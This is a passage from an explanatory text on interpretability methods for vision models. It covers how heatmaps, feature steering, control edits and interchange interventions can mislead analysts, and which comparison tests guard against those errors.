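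StylEx tries every possible change, so it doesn't depend on saliency maps, but it does depend on the generator. The retinal images show that a generator can miss features too.

### When a region contains several features

Adding noise to the water around a drake shows that the classifier needs something in that part of the picture, but not whether it is the colour, the ripples or the reflection. One of Singla and Feizi's heatmaps for a single unit highlighted both a cougar and some wires, and only a copy of the image altered to increase the unit's activation made it clear that the unit responded to the wires.

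Guessing the feature from highlighted photographs can introduce a systematic error. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse-autoencoder features in the image encoders of two vision-language models. Researchers usually label such a feature by showing a model the images that activate it most. The team instead gave the encoder a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the encoder's internal values, and asked the language model to describe the image. For one feature, the top images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries.

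They examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in one of their scores. Given heatmaps over the top images, the language model Gemma 3 described an animal for 125 features that concerned the background. They chose these features because the methods disagreed on them, so the error is presumably less common overall.

Heatmaps can produce better labels than steering, however. The team generated new images from each label and checked whether they activated the feature more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, they did so 68% of the time with labels from steering and 79% with labels from heatmaps of the top images, where chance is 50%. Using both methods together raised the rate to 84%. The experiment also shows what a feature means to the language model that reads the encoder, which may differ from what the feature does in a classifier.

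An analyst can test a salient region of a photograph, such as a tag in one corner, by varying its content and location separately. They can recolour the tag in place, replace it with a different tag, and move the original tag to another corner. If the original tag has the same effect on the score in every position, the high-level variable is "tag present". If any object placed in the original corner has that effect, the location matters more than the tag.

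### When an edit changes too much

Editing one feature usually changes others, as the jay's copyright caption shows. Confining the edit to a region leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but the network may still respond to the damage the edit causes rather than to the change in the feature. To check for this, the analyst needs a comparison edit that does similar damage but leaves the feature intact.

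In *Proactive Pseudo-Intervention*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) built such a comparison into training. They blacked out the pixels that a saliency map marked in an image and trained the network to stop giving the correct label. A network could learn to do this just by detecting blacked-out pixels, so they also blacked out pixels using a different image's map and trained the network to keep giving the correct label. An analyst can use the same pair of edits to test a finished network. If the different image's map lowers the score just as much, the marked pixels have no special importance.

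The equivalent control inside a network is a random direction. Ferrando and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as their features, and the explanations were substantially worse on every measure. For edits that continue until the answer changes, the control is to run the same search in random regions of equal size and compare how large a change each region needs.

### When several rules fit

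More than one rule can fit the results of every intervention the analyst has tried, as the three rules for the four pixels did when both pixels went black together. The problem is worse when a program also searches for where the network stores a variable.

In *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, Bunnapradist trained a ResNet-18 on drawings from three invented classes. Each class had its own background colour and its own pair of shapes, and each type of shape had its own colour, so all three properties helped predict the class. For each property, a program learned which combination of hidden values to swap between two images so that the network would give the predicted answer. The swaps produced that answer 95% of the time for background colour, 76% for the colour of a shape and 68% for its type.

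Bunnapradist concludes that the network relies mostly on the background. That is plausible, but if the background alone determined the class, swapping a shape's colour should almost never have changed the answer. The network may combine the properties, or the program may have learned to swap values that change the class regardless of which property they represent, a danger that Sutter and colleagues demonstrated with untrained language models. Such a coincidental fit is a real risk with only 60 pairs of images per property.

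Repeating the search on a network with random weights would show how much of the success comes from the search itself. So would searching for a property that can't matter, such as the position of the shapes, which was random in every class. Testing on new pairs of images would catch a fit that works only for the original 60. To choose between the rules that pass these tests, the analyst needs images for which they make different predictions, such as a drawing with the background of one class and the shapes of another.
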